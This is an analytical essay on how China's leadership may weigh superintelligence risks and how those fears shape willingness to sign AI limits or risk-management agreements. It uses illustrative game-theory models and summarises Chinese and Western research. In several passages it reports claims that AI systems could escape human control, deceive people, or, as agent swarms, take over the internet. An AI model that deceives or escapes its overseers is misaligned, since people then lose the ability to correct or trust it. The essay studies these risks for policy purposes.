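# How China's leaders see the risks of superintelligence, and what that means for international agreements on AI

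## What Beijing might fear, and who decides there

China has the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industry outside the United States, so an international agreement on the most powerful AI systems would achieve little without it. Whether China's leaders would join one depends largely on which dangers they see in the technology, and their public statements do not make that clear.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In November Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and asked the United States to help ensure that AI "always remains under human control",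 in the words of Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper. Xi had already made the same point at the White House on 24 September, ten days after the ministry's rebuke, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

Chinese officials rejected one warning about AI and issued another within two weeks. The two positions may well be consistent, because "the dangers of AI" covers several distinct fears, and a government can want one kind of agreement about them while refusing another.

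### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Definitions vary slightly. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, for instance, defines AGI as AI that matches humans and superintelligence as AI that surpasses them in every domain. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence exists. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the newest models are extremely good at particular jobs but still nowhere near superintelligence.

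Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. It does not require superintelligence. Amodei predicted in his essay that a swarm of AI "agents", programs that carry out long tasks on their own, might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Chinese official texts use the word *shikong* (失控), "losing control", and analysts disagree about how much it covers.

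A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough to let one state dominate or disarm its rivals. In this case the AI may work exactly as its owners want, and the danger to everyone else comes from who those owners are.

The American government has recently made this vocabulary harder to use. On 22 September 2026 Trump announced that his administration would call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and a week later he signed an executive order to that effect. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints it in full. The order applies the term to whatever American law already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, which would include a program that recommends films. Mondaq's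 *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a legal commentary, treats the order as changing the terminology but not the range of technologies covered. According to Hindustan Times, the aim was to improve AI's reputation with Americans worried about electricity prices and jobs. Trump also gave his science adviser sixty days, which ended on 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, so the meaning could still change.

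After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI (Tulsa Today, *Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called it an AI dialogue, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. The delegates may well discuss superintelligence, but the White House's name for the talks isn't evidence that they have agreed to.

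### Four dangers

A government can see at least four dangers in advanced AI. They are worth distinguishing because an official can take one very seriously and think the others overblown.

One fear is that China's own systems escape control. That would harm the people who built them as well as everybody else, and building them first would give no protection. Xi's phrase about human control fits this fear, but it also fits more modest ones. After the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving SI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A leader could want an officer to approve a missile launch without believing that AI could escape human control altogether.

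Another danger is that a rival gains a decisive advantage. Two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, described something close to this in an article arguing that the United States had turned its lead in AI into a tool for preserving its hegemony, and that generative AI would divide the world into "haves and have-nots". *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati, who works on Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, and Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, discussed the article in April 2024. Chen Yixin, who became minister of state security in 2022, made a related complaint in September 2026, in an essay published the day after Amodei's. He accused "certain nations", which the Korea Times took to mean the United States, of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. But being held back economically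 is much milder than being dominated or disarmed, and not every Chinese complaint about American technology policy should be read as a fear of the latter.

AI could also weaken the government's control at home. Chen warned in his essay that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, along with its critical information infrastructure. Creemers traces the leadership's worry about outside influences on public opinion back to at least 1989, the year of the Tiananmen protests. A popular chatbot can pose this risk without being superintelligent, simply by giving an answer to a political question that the government considers wrong.

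Finally, Beijing might fear what China would lose by holding back on AI. In 2017 the government published a plan for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Leaders who believe that AI will determine which economies grow, and whose technology other countries adopt, will see a slowdown as a loss even if it prevents an accident. According to Creemers's summary of the reasoning in the Chinese documents, China must catch up in advanced technology to safeguard its autonomy and security, or face Western hegemony again.

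### What makes these dangers pressing

Any government could have these fears, but China's circumstances make them stronger, starting with its dependence on foreign chips. Training and running advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the best come from American designers, above all Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Chinese government describes such measures as containment, an attempt to hold back China's development. Sinocism's *US "seriously distorts and exaggerates China's measures"* quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, who in October 2025 accused Washington of coercing other countries to join in "suppressing and containing China". On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department extended the restrictions to remote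 access, which means renting computing power on chips in another country. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press this closed a loophole through which China had used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Domestic chips were not a ready substitute, at least in 2025. Transformer's newsletter article *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*, from September 2025, examined the plans of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, which had promised a computing cluster of more than 520,000 of its new chips for 2026. Such chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and this memory was in short supply. Huawei was relying on foreign stocks, mostly from Samsung, that it had bought before American controls took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis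 expected the Chinese manufacturer CXMT to produce enough memory in 2026 for at most 300,000 of an older Huawei chip. Those figures are more than a year old, and supply may have improved since.

An American lead in AI would matter more to Beijing because of Taiwan. The Chinese government claims the island, the United States sells it arms, and Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Xi raised Taiwan in Shenzhen in a conversation that also covered AI, and Wu Xinbo, dean of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that the issue bore directly on strategic stability between the two powers. In the newspaper's report, neither man connected Taiwan with AI. The connection is a plausible inference, because if AI did give one side a large military edge, Chinese commanders would most expect to encounter it in a conflict over Taiwan.

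Beijing may also fear for the economy. Growth has slowed from around ten per cent a year in the 2000s to around five, and Xi has looked for new sources of growth in what he calls "new productive forces", above all homegrown technology. In Arcesati's reading of its documents, the government sees AI's greatest promise in upgrading manufacturing. In her introduction to an essay by Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, she describes the leadership's approach as pragmatic and focused on specific uses of AI, yet calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all the country's problems "messianic". In *China's AI Strategy*, Di expects unemployment, deeper inequality and social conflict. Arcesati notes that such thinking partly reflects a wider debate among influential technical experts and policy advisers. The leadership therefore has reason to fear both slow growth without AI and possible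 unemployment if AI succeeds.

The Party's control of information is a constraint that few other leading AI powers share. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a programme to govern the algorithms companies use to choose what users see. Developers of generative AI now work under detailed technical standards, intended partly to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. Arcesati calls the obligations cumbersome, while Creemers thinks the authorities regard them as a burden companies must accept to do business.

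The last pressure comes from China's ambitions abroad. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) reports that Xi attended the conference in Shanghai for the first time that July. The government used the event to launch a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding member countries, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. Chinese companies support this effort by charging low prices and releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Di wants the state to go much further and use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible onto Chinese AI. He compares the strategy to Mao's encirclement of the cities from the countryside. A government with that plan could lose customers and followers if its companies stopped improving their models.

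### Who decides, and who advises

The Communist Party has final authority. Its Politburo, made up of about two dozen senior officials, sets the direction of policy, and the Politburo's Standing Committee, which usually has seven members, holds most of the power. Xi leads both as the party's general secretary. The State Council, the cabinet headed by Premier Li Qiang, turns the party's decisions into plans, budgets and regulations.

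Below them, several institutions deal with AI. The Cyberspace Administration polices content and also serves as the office of a party commission that Xi chairs. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturers and the technology industry. The Ministry of State Security looks for foreign threats. The foreign ministry speaks for China in negotiations, and the commerce ministry responds to American export controls. In November 2026 the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rules on remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

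An official's job seems to affect which dangers he talks about. Chen, at state security, wrote about hostile forces, while Wu Zhaohui, as deputy minister of science and technology, wrote about brain-computer interfaces and a new industrial revolution. This is a reason to be cautious when a single official's essay appears abroad as "China's view".

Scientists and research institutes advise all of these bodies. The Politburo holds occasional study sessions at which an outside expert lectures the members. Gao Wen of Peking University gave the lecture on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave another in April 2025. The industry ministry has its own research arm, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose white paper on AI-generated content Arcesati and Creemers examined. Other writers are much further from power. Huang is a professor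 of journalism, and Yao was a master's student when their article appeared. Their article is good evidence of the arguments circulating among Chinese academics, but weak evidence at best of what the Standing Committee thinks.

### How outsiders can tell

The Politburo does not publish its debates. Foreigners see short official summaries of meetings, speeches edited for release, ministry statements, state media, and the writings of advisers whom the leaders may or may not listen to.

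Outsiders should be cautious about saying what Xi believes about the survival of humanity, since they cannot establish even whether he liked the term "Super Intelligence". Trump wrote after the September talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, and the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use it. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), China's foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account.

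Public statements can also be negotiating tactics. In September 2025, just before a call between Trump and Xi on trade, Chinese companies and regulators made a series of announcements suggesting that China no longer needed Nvidia. At the same time, the government was asking the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Transformer inferred that the announcements were meant to win permission to buy better American chips. This is a guess about motives, but the request for memory is hard to reconcile with the claim of independence.

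For this reason, actions usually deserve more weight than words, especially actions that require a sacrifice. The content rules for chatbots burden Chinese companies while they race American ones, and a government that accepts this burden probably does fear what AI could do to its political control. A Chinese leader gives up nothing by telling an American president that AI should stay under human control, so the remark alone is much weaker evidence. Actions can also be ambiguous: heavy spending on chips would be equally consistent with a government seeking a decisive advantage and one that only wanted better factories.

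### Limits and risk management

A government's fears also affect the kind of agreement it might sign. Under an agreement on limits, states slow, cap or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Each side gives something up, so each will want verification, a way to check that the other is complying. An agreement on risk management requires less of the parties, who share warnings, tests or safety practices and go on developing AI as they like.

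The Washington summit produced measures to manage the risks of AI. Besides the dialogue, the two governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent also described an understanding about military decisions. This too is risk management, since a rule about how armies use AI does not restrict its development.

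Sorting the Chinese statements this way removes much of their apparent contradiction. Amodei asked for limits, coupled with chip restrictions intended to keep the United States ahead. Xi asked for communication and coordination on safety risks. A government could reject the first and propose the second without contradicting itself, whether it feared losing control of AI a great deal or hardly at all. Washington was also not offering limits for Xi to accept or refuse. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the assembled Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology.

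## How beliefs about danger affect willingness to agree

If an American president offered Beijing an agreement on limits, Xi and his colleagues would have to compare it with what they expected from continuing without one. Their choice would depend on their beliefs about how likely China was to win the race, how bad an American victory would be, and how likely the winner was to lose control of the superintelligence it had built. A simple model with two states shows how these beliefs interact. Its numbers are made up for illustration, since nobody has measured how much Politburo members value superintelligence.

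### The value of racing

Suppose two states can either race to superintelligence or agree to stop short of it. If both race, one of them gets there first. A state has a chance q of being the winner. Winning is worth W to it, and a rival's win costs it L. There is also a chance c that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs each state X. The race is then worth, on average:

V = (1 − c)(qW − (1 − q)L) − cX

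The W and L terms describe an ordinary contest, which matters only if people stay in control. The X term is the same for a state whether it or its rival built the AI. An agreement on limits that both sides keep is worth 0, so a state prefers it whenever V is negative.

Suppose W is 100, L is 60 and X is 200. A trailing state has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and its leaders think AI is perfectly controllable, so c is zero. For them the race is worth (0.3 × 100) − (0.7 × 60), or −12. Although they aren't afraid of AI, they would rather have the agreement because they expect to lose the race.

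The leading state has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race, and the race is worth 52 to it if c is zero. It prefers the agreement only if c is above about 21 per cent.

| Chance of winning | Value of the race if c is zero | The state prefers the agreement if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −12 | 0 (it always prefers it) |
| 40% | 4 | 2% |
| 50% | 20 | 9% |
| 60% | 36 | 15% |
| 70% | 52 | 21% |

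A Chinese offer to stop would be weak evidence that China's leaders feared losing control of AI, because they might make the same offer if they merely thought they were behind. An American offer would be stronger evidence that America's leaders had that fear, if they thought they were ahead.

The table also shows how much confidence matters. If the leaders of a trailing state come to believe that better domestic chips have raised its chances from 30 to 50 per cent, they will go from always wanting the agreement to refusing it unless c is above 9 per cent. This can happen without any change in how much they fear AI.

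### Cheating

The analysis so far has assumed that both states comply. Suppose instead that one races in secret while the other complies, and that the cheater is then certain to win. Cheating is worth 100(1 − c) − 200c, or 100 − 300c, which is positive as long as c is below one third. A state can therefore sincerely prefer the agreement to an open race and still be tempted to break it.

At a c of 25 per cent, for example, both states would rather keep an agreement than race. The payoffs are as follows, with the leading state's first:

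| | Trailing state complies | Trailing state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading state complies** | 0, 0 | −95, 25 |
| **Leading state races** | 25, −95 | −11, −59 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The leading state gets 25 for racing and 0 for complying if its rival complies, and −11 for racing and −95 for complying if its rival races. The trailing state reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will" follows the same logic.

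Once c is above one third, neither state would cheat on a partner it trusted. At 40 per cent, for example, cheating on a compliant partner is worth −20. But a state that expected its rival to race would still race, because being the only one to comply is worse. This is a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game. Both restraint and racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.

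When c is below 21 per cent, the leading state would rather race than have an agreement that everyone kept, so it faces no dilemma, and even perfect verification would not change its preference.

Verification matters a great deal to a trailing state, but its leaders can tolerate weaker verification if they expect a race to end badly for everyone. Suppose they put c at 10 per cent. An open race is then worth about −31 to them. If they comply while their rival cheats undetected, they are certain to lose, an outcome worth −74. Assume for simplicity that any cheating they detect stops before it does harm. They should then accept the agreement only if they put the chance of undetected cheating below about 42 per cent. If they saw no danger of losing control, the limit would be 20 per cent.

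Greater fear of the rival, represented by a higher L, makes the race less attractive because the state may lose it, but also makes the agreement less attractive because the rival may cheat. In this model, greater fear makes a state more willing to agree only if it thinks undetected cheating is less likely than its own defeat in an open race. The trailing state must therefore put the chance of undetected cheating below 70 per cent, and the leading state must put it below 30 per cent. Beijing's fear of American domination could make it either more or less willing to sign, depending on how well it thought it could monitor American laboratories.

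### Agreements that preserve the gap

An agreement might also leave the trailing state permanently behind. If that were a loss of 15 for the trailing state, it would race unless c was above about 1.6 per cent. With a loss of 50, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

Amodei's combination of a slowdown and chip restrictions resembled this kind of agreement. Beijing's hostile response is therefore weak evidence of how much it fears losing control. Leaders who put that risk at one in six could reasonably have refused if they thought being stuck in second place would be bad enough.

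An agreement on risk management would lower c while letting both states keep racing to win. With these numbers, each percentage-point reduction in c is worth about 2.5 to the leading state and 1.9 to the trailing one. But success could weaken the states' interest in limits. A leading state that puts c at 25 per cent prefers to stop, but it will prefer to race if shared testing persuades it that c is only 15 per cent. That change is reasonable if the tests have made AI safer, but it is dangerous if officials have been reassured without any real reduction in risk.

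### Hostility and carelessness

The model treats c as fixed, but states can also choose how careful to be while they race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The safety level runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

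A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. An enmity of 1 means the rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, two teams at full enmity (e = 1) face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and five teams face an 80 per cent chance. With two teams and an enmity of one half, the chance is zero.

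Hostility makes the race more dangerous because each team takes more risks to avoid losing to the others. Beijing's fear of American domination could raise the chance of an accident in China, and Washington's fear of China could do the same in America. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, so a third country that joined could undo much of the benefit of an agreement between the two leading powers. But additional teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot.

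Armstrong and colleagues also found that information usually increases the danger. With two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67 per cent if each also knows the other's. A team that can see a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Inspections could raise the same problem, because they might reveal how advanced the other side's AI is. But the teams in the model are racing without an agreement, so the result doesn't show that monitoring a treaty would be harmful.

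### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Other researchers have asked when a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets a benefit A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss from the extra danger.

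The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if a country's expected gain from accelerating while the other holds back, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than the shared cost. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the gain is 18, and a shared cost above 18 turns the dilemma into a coordination game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

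Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. If AGI seems far off, these returns dominate, and the threat of a permanent race can deter each country from breaking its word. This works only if both countries earn more from steady development than they would if both accelerated. A government counting on AI to revive its economy may not believe that steady development would earn it more.

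In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it a trust dilemma. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. They argue that, if so, a rival might go to war to prevent it, and losing control of an AI strong enough to defeat great powers would be terrible. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people the means to overthrow their own government. Their example is American democracy, but the leaders of a one-party state could well have the same worry about whoever ran their AI laboratories.

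A state that recognises the danger could still rationally choose to build superintelligence, as the two authors show. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the AI. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. It therefore builds the AI. Verification would reverse that decision if it reduced the perceived chance of China building the AI to below 10 per cent.

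Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because mutual restraint would be so much better than a race. In their illustrative example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

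That result depends heavily on the payoffs. In the invented model, with c at 40 per cent, the trailing state would need to be about 59 per cent confident that its rival was complying, and the leading state about 77 per cent. Neither set of numbers comes from evidence about real governments, so the models can't be used to determine how much verification would be enough. They do show that the more leaders fear the race, the less verification they should require. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic only about controls on superintelligence. They expect controls on AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

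In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the prisoner's dilemma as the reasoning of people who want to race, and then dispute its assumptions. They say a race increases the risks of loss of control, deliberate misuse, preventive war, and a series of disruptions that societies cannot absorb. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They think racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a state's own choices affect what its opponent does.

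In the invented model, their doubts about domination would lower both W and L. If both are halved, the leading state wants an agreement once c is above about 12 per cent, down from 21, and cheating stops being worthwhile at 20 per cent instead of 33. Lowering L alone can make a trailing state less willing to agree. If it came to expect a loss of only 20 from a rival's win, but still valued its own win at 100, the race would be worth 16 to it and it would no longer want limits unless c exceeded about 7 per cent. An American promise never to use AI against China might therefore make an agreement on limits less attractive to Beijing, if Beijing believed the promise.

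### A cautious leader and a reckless follower

In the invented model, the trailing state wants an agreement more than the leading one does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing.

One model of an AI race has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. It assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the winner has been racing, a figure based on surveys of experts. The harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. The outcome depends on the size of that harm and on the gap between the states. Both may pause, both may race, or they may face a trust dilemma. In a fourth outcome, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has a small chance of overtaking.

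Their formulas show that the laggard may need to expect much greater harm than the frontrunner before it stops racing. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little technological uncertainty, and the frontrunner would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both behaved alike. The frontrunner will then pause, whatever the laggard does, once the harm from losing control would exceed about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. The laggard will keep racing against a paused frontrunner until that harm reaches about 3.6 times the value of a safe win.

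The contrast with the invented model arises mostly because the two models define pausing differently. Roussel and colleagues write about a moratorium, but in their equations a state that pauses can still win. It behaves more like a developer that moves more slowly because it takes every precaution. A frontrunner can do this and keep most of its advantage, whereas a laggard that does it will probably lose. In the invented model, nobody builds superintelligence while the agreement is kept, which suits a state that expected to come second. China's interest in an agreement would therefore depend on whether it stopped the race or only made everyone finish more carefully, in the same order. A trailing state that welcomed a firm ban might still exploit a voluntary American pause.

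They argue that governments increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since November 2023. These are better evidence of Western opinion than of what Politburo members believe.

### Mistaking caution for aggression

Players in a simple prisoner's dilemma race even though they understand each other perfectly, but real governments can also race because they misunderstand each other. In a security dilemma, one state arms itself to feel safer, its rival sees this as a threat and arms in response, and both become less safe. The problem is worse when other states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

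*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that governments can't count AI capabilities as easily as aircraft and missiles, and that the available tests are imprecise. Rivals may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may suspect the other of being close to a breakthrough. The paper also argues that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but could feel compelled to if it concludes that the United States is doing so.

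In the model, a burst of American investment might lower China's estimate of its own chances, which would make an agreement more attractive. But it might also convince Chinese leaders that the Americans would cheat. Which effect was stronger would depend on verification and on what Chinese leaders already believed about American intentions.

Talking can help with a security dilemma, because at least one side is wrong about the other and might learn otherwise. It helps much less in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other would prefer mutual restraint but would still cheat.

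### What these models leave out

In the invented model, both states put the same value on c. The RAND model also assumes that the two countries agree about the dangers, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact. Real governments may disagree widely. Suppose the trailing state puts the chance of losing control at 40 per cent and the leading state puts it at 5 per cent. The trailing state badly wants limits, but the race is still worth 39 to the leading state, so there is no agreement. Fear in Beijing would not be enough to produce an agreement if Washington did not share it. The more frightened government would also find it hard to persuade the other, which might see its warnings as an attempt to gain time.

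Governments are also divided. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration must win elections, and may harm the country in the long run to do so. China's ministries could disagree in their estimates of every quantity in the model. A single value of c for "China" does not specify whose estimate the Standing Committee would act on.

The invented model also treats any rival's win as a loss. That may be too pessimistic, since a safe superintelligence in one country could produce medicines and technologies that others could use. The RAND model includes such shared benefits by giving the second country a positive payoff. If a rival's safe win were worth 20 to the trailing state instead of −60, the race would be worth 44, and the state would refuse limits unless c exceeded 18 per cent. Countries that hope to share in the benefits are less hostile, but they also have more to lose by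 stopping.

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and their interests differ from those of their states. A company may keep much of the profit from winning the race but suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If the owners of a leading company had the same chances and gains as the leading state, but counted only a tenth of X, they would want to keep racing until c reached 72 per cent. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can set the pace for their companies. Any government that signed an agreement on limits, whether in China or the United States, would have to ensure that it could.

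## The view that fear of losing control makes Beijing a willing partner

Some campaigners against a race to superintelligence think China would be easier to persuade than most Americans assume. They argue that a superintelligence that escaped human control would end the Communist Party's rule as well as the American government's, so the party, which prizes control, has good reason not to build one. China is also behind, and a mutual halt would save it from losing the race. They conclude that Beijing would join an agreement on limits if Washington made a serious offer.

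### A race nobody can win

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, has made this case repeatedly. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) he distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

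He has applied the argument to China's leaders. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he told a technology conference that "they like their power" and asked why they would lose it by letting a Chinese company build AGI. In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he said Beijing would have this incentive "even if the U.S. didn't exist".

In the invented model, a suicide race is one in which c, the chance that the winner loses control, is close to 100 per cent. A state then gains almost nothing by racing, even if its rival races. If c is 90 per cent, the trailing state's expected value is about −181 if it joins the race and −186 if it holds back alone.

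This is why Tegmark's plan starts with national safety standards rather than a treaty. Each government would set standards for its own companies purely to protect itself, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, so the United States and China would not have to trust each other at the start. Companies could sell "tool AI", his term for AI that people can control, but they could not release AGI until they had quantitative evidence that it was controllable. Once both countries had standards, they would harmonise them and push the rest of the world to adopt them.

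But the plan works only if leaders think disaster is nearly certain. Leaders who put c at only 40 per cent would be in the trust dilemma described earlier, and would hold back only if they expected the other side to do the same.

Rendall and colleagues draw on the study of international relations to reach a similar view of the two countries' interests. They point out that no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans as well.

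They argue that China is not yet racing, since they find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States.

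"In public" matters here because a secret programme would leave much the same record. A government may also not be pursuing superintelligence because it thinks the technology is a long way off. It would then lose little by banning superintelligence itself, but might well reject limits on computing power that also slowed ordinary AI.

### What Chinese scientists say

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, collected Chinese statements in a short memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo quotes officials from Xi down who call for human control, shared rules and early warnings, but none of them proposes stopping or capping AI development. It also quotes scientists, who are much blunter than the officials.

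Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He has also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argued the same year that the United States and China should build trust to address such risks.

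Zeng explained his fears at more length in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited him to a panel on Capitol Hill with Tegmark, the Canada-based AI researcher David Krueger, and Xue Lan, a science policy specialist at Tsinghua. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said people could lose control by handing decisions to AI, or by failing to notice in time that they needed to step in, because AI may work too quickly. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI completely safe, and compared the problem to the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing discovered in mathematics.

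Zeng referred to a statement on stopping superintelligence that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported, but he does not want to stop it for ever. He told Sanders that he objected to the way companies currently design AI, and that a scientific breakthrough might produce a "super altruistic" superintelligence that could live alongside people. His position is compatible with a long pause, but he would eventually disagree with a government that wanted a permanent ban.

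Xue's proposals on the panel were more modest. He called existing international efforts fragmented, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and the rivalry between the major powers. He wanted American and Chinese scientists to develop safety standards and protocols together, and both countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. He rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China, but described a "global race" to build the best models that are also safe and reliable. These proposals would all fit within an agreement on risk management.

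Xiao's article in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that no country can manage alone, along with cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability. She calls for dialogue on safety standards, crisis communication, risk evaluation and confidence-building measures. She also writes that China has consistently highlighted digital inequality and access to AI, while much of the international debate has focused on the risks of the most advanced systems. This is awkward for MIRI's case because Xiao, whom MIRI quotes, describes China's priorities as different from MIRI's.

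MIRI also points to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it calls China's AI safety institute, dating it to June 2025. Xue, Zeng and Yao are among its leaders, and its website describes AI governance as "vital to the future of humanity". American officials who wanted to discuss loss of control would therefore find sympathetic counterparts there. But the memo offers no evidence that the association can inspect Chinese companies or make them stop anything.

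### The unofficial dialogues

Some of these scholars have been talking to Americans for years in Track 2 dialogues, where experts and former officials meet without formally representing their governments. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of these talks on AI and security since October 2019.

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao, from the Tsinghua side, says that Track 2 discussions have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and that many experts on both sides have similar worries whatever their politics. The Tsinghua and Brookings dialogue has also produced three reports on terminology. Shared terms matter because two governments that can't agree on AI terms could easily misunderstand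 each other about "losing control" of AI.

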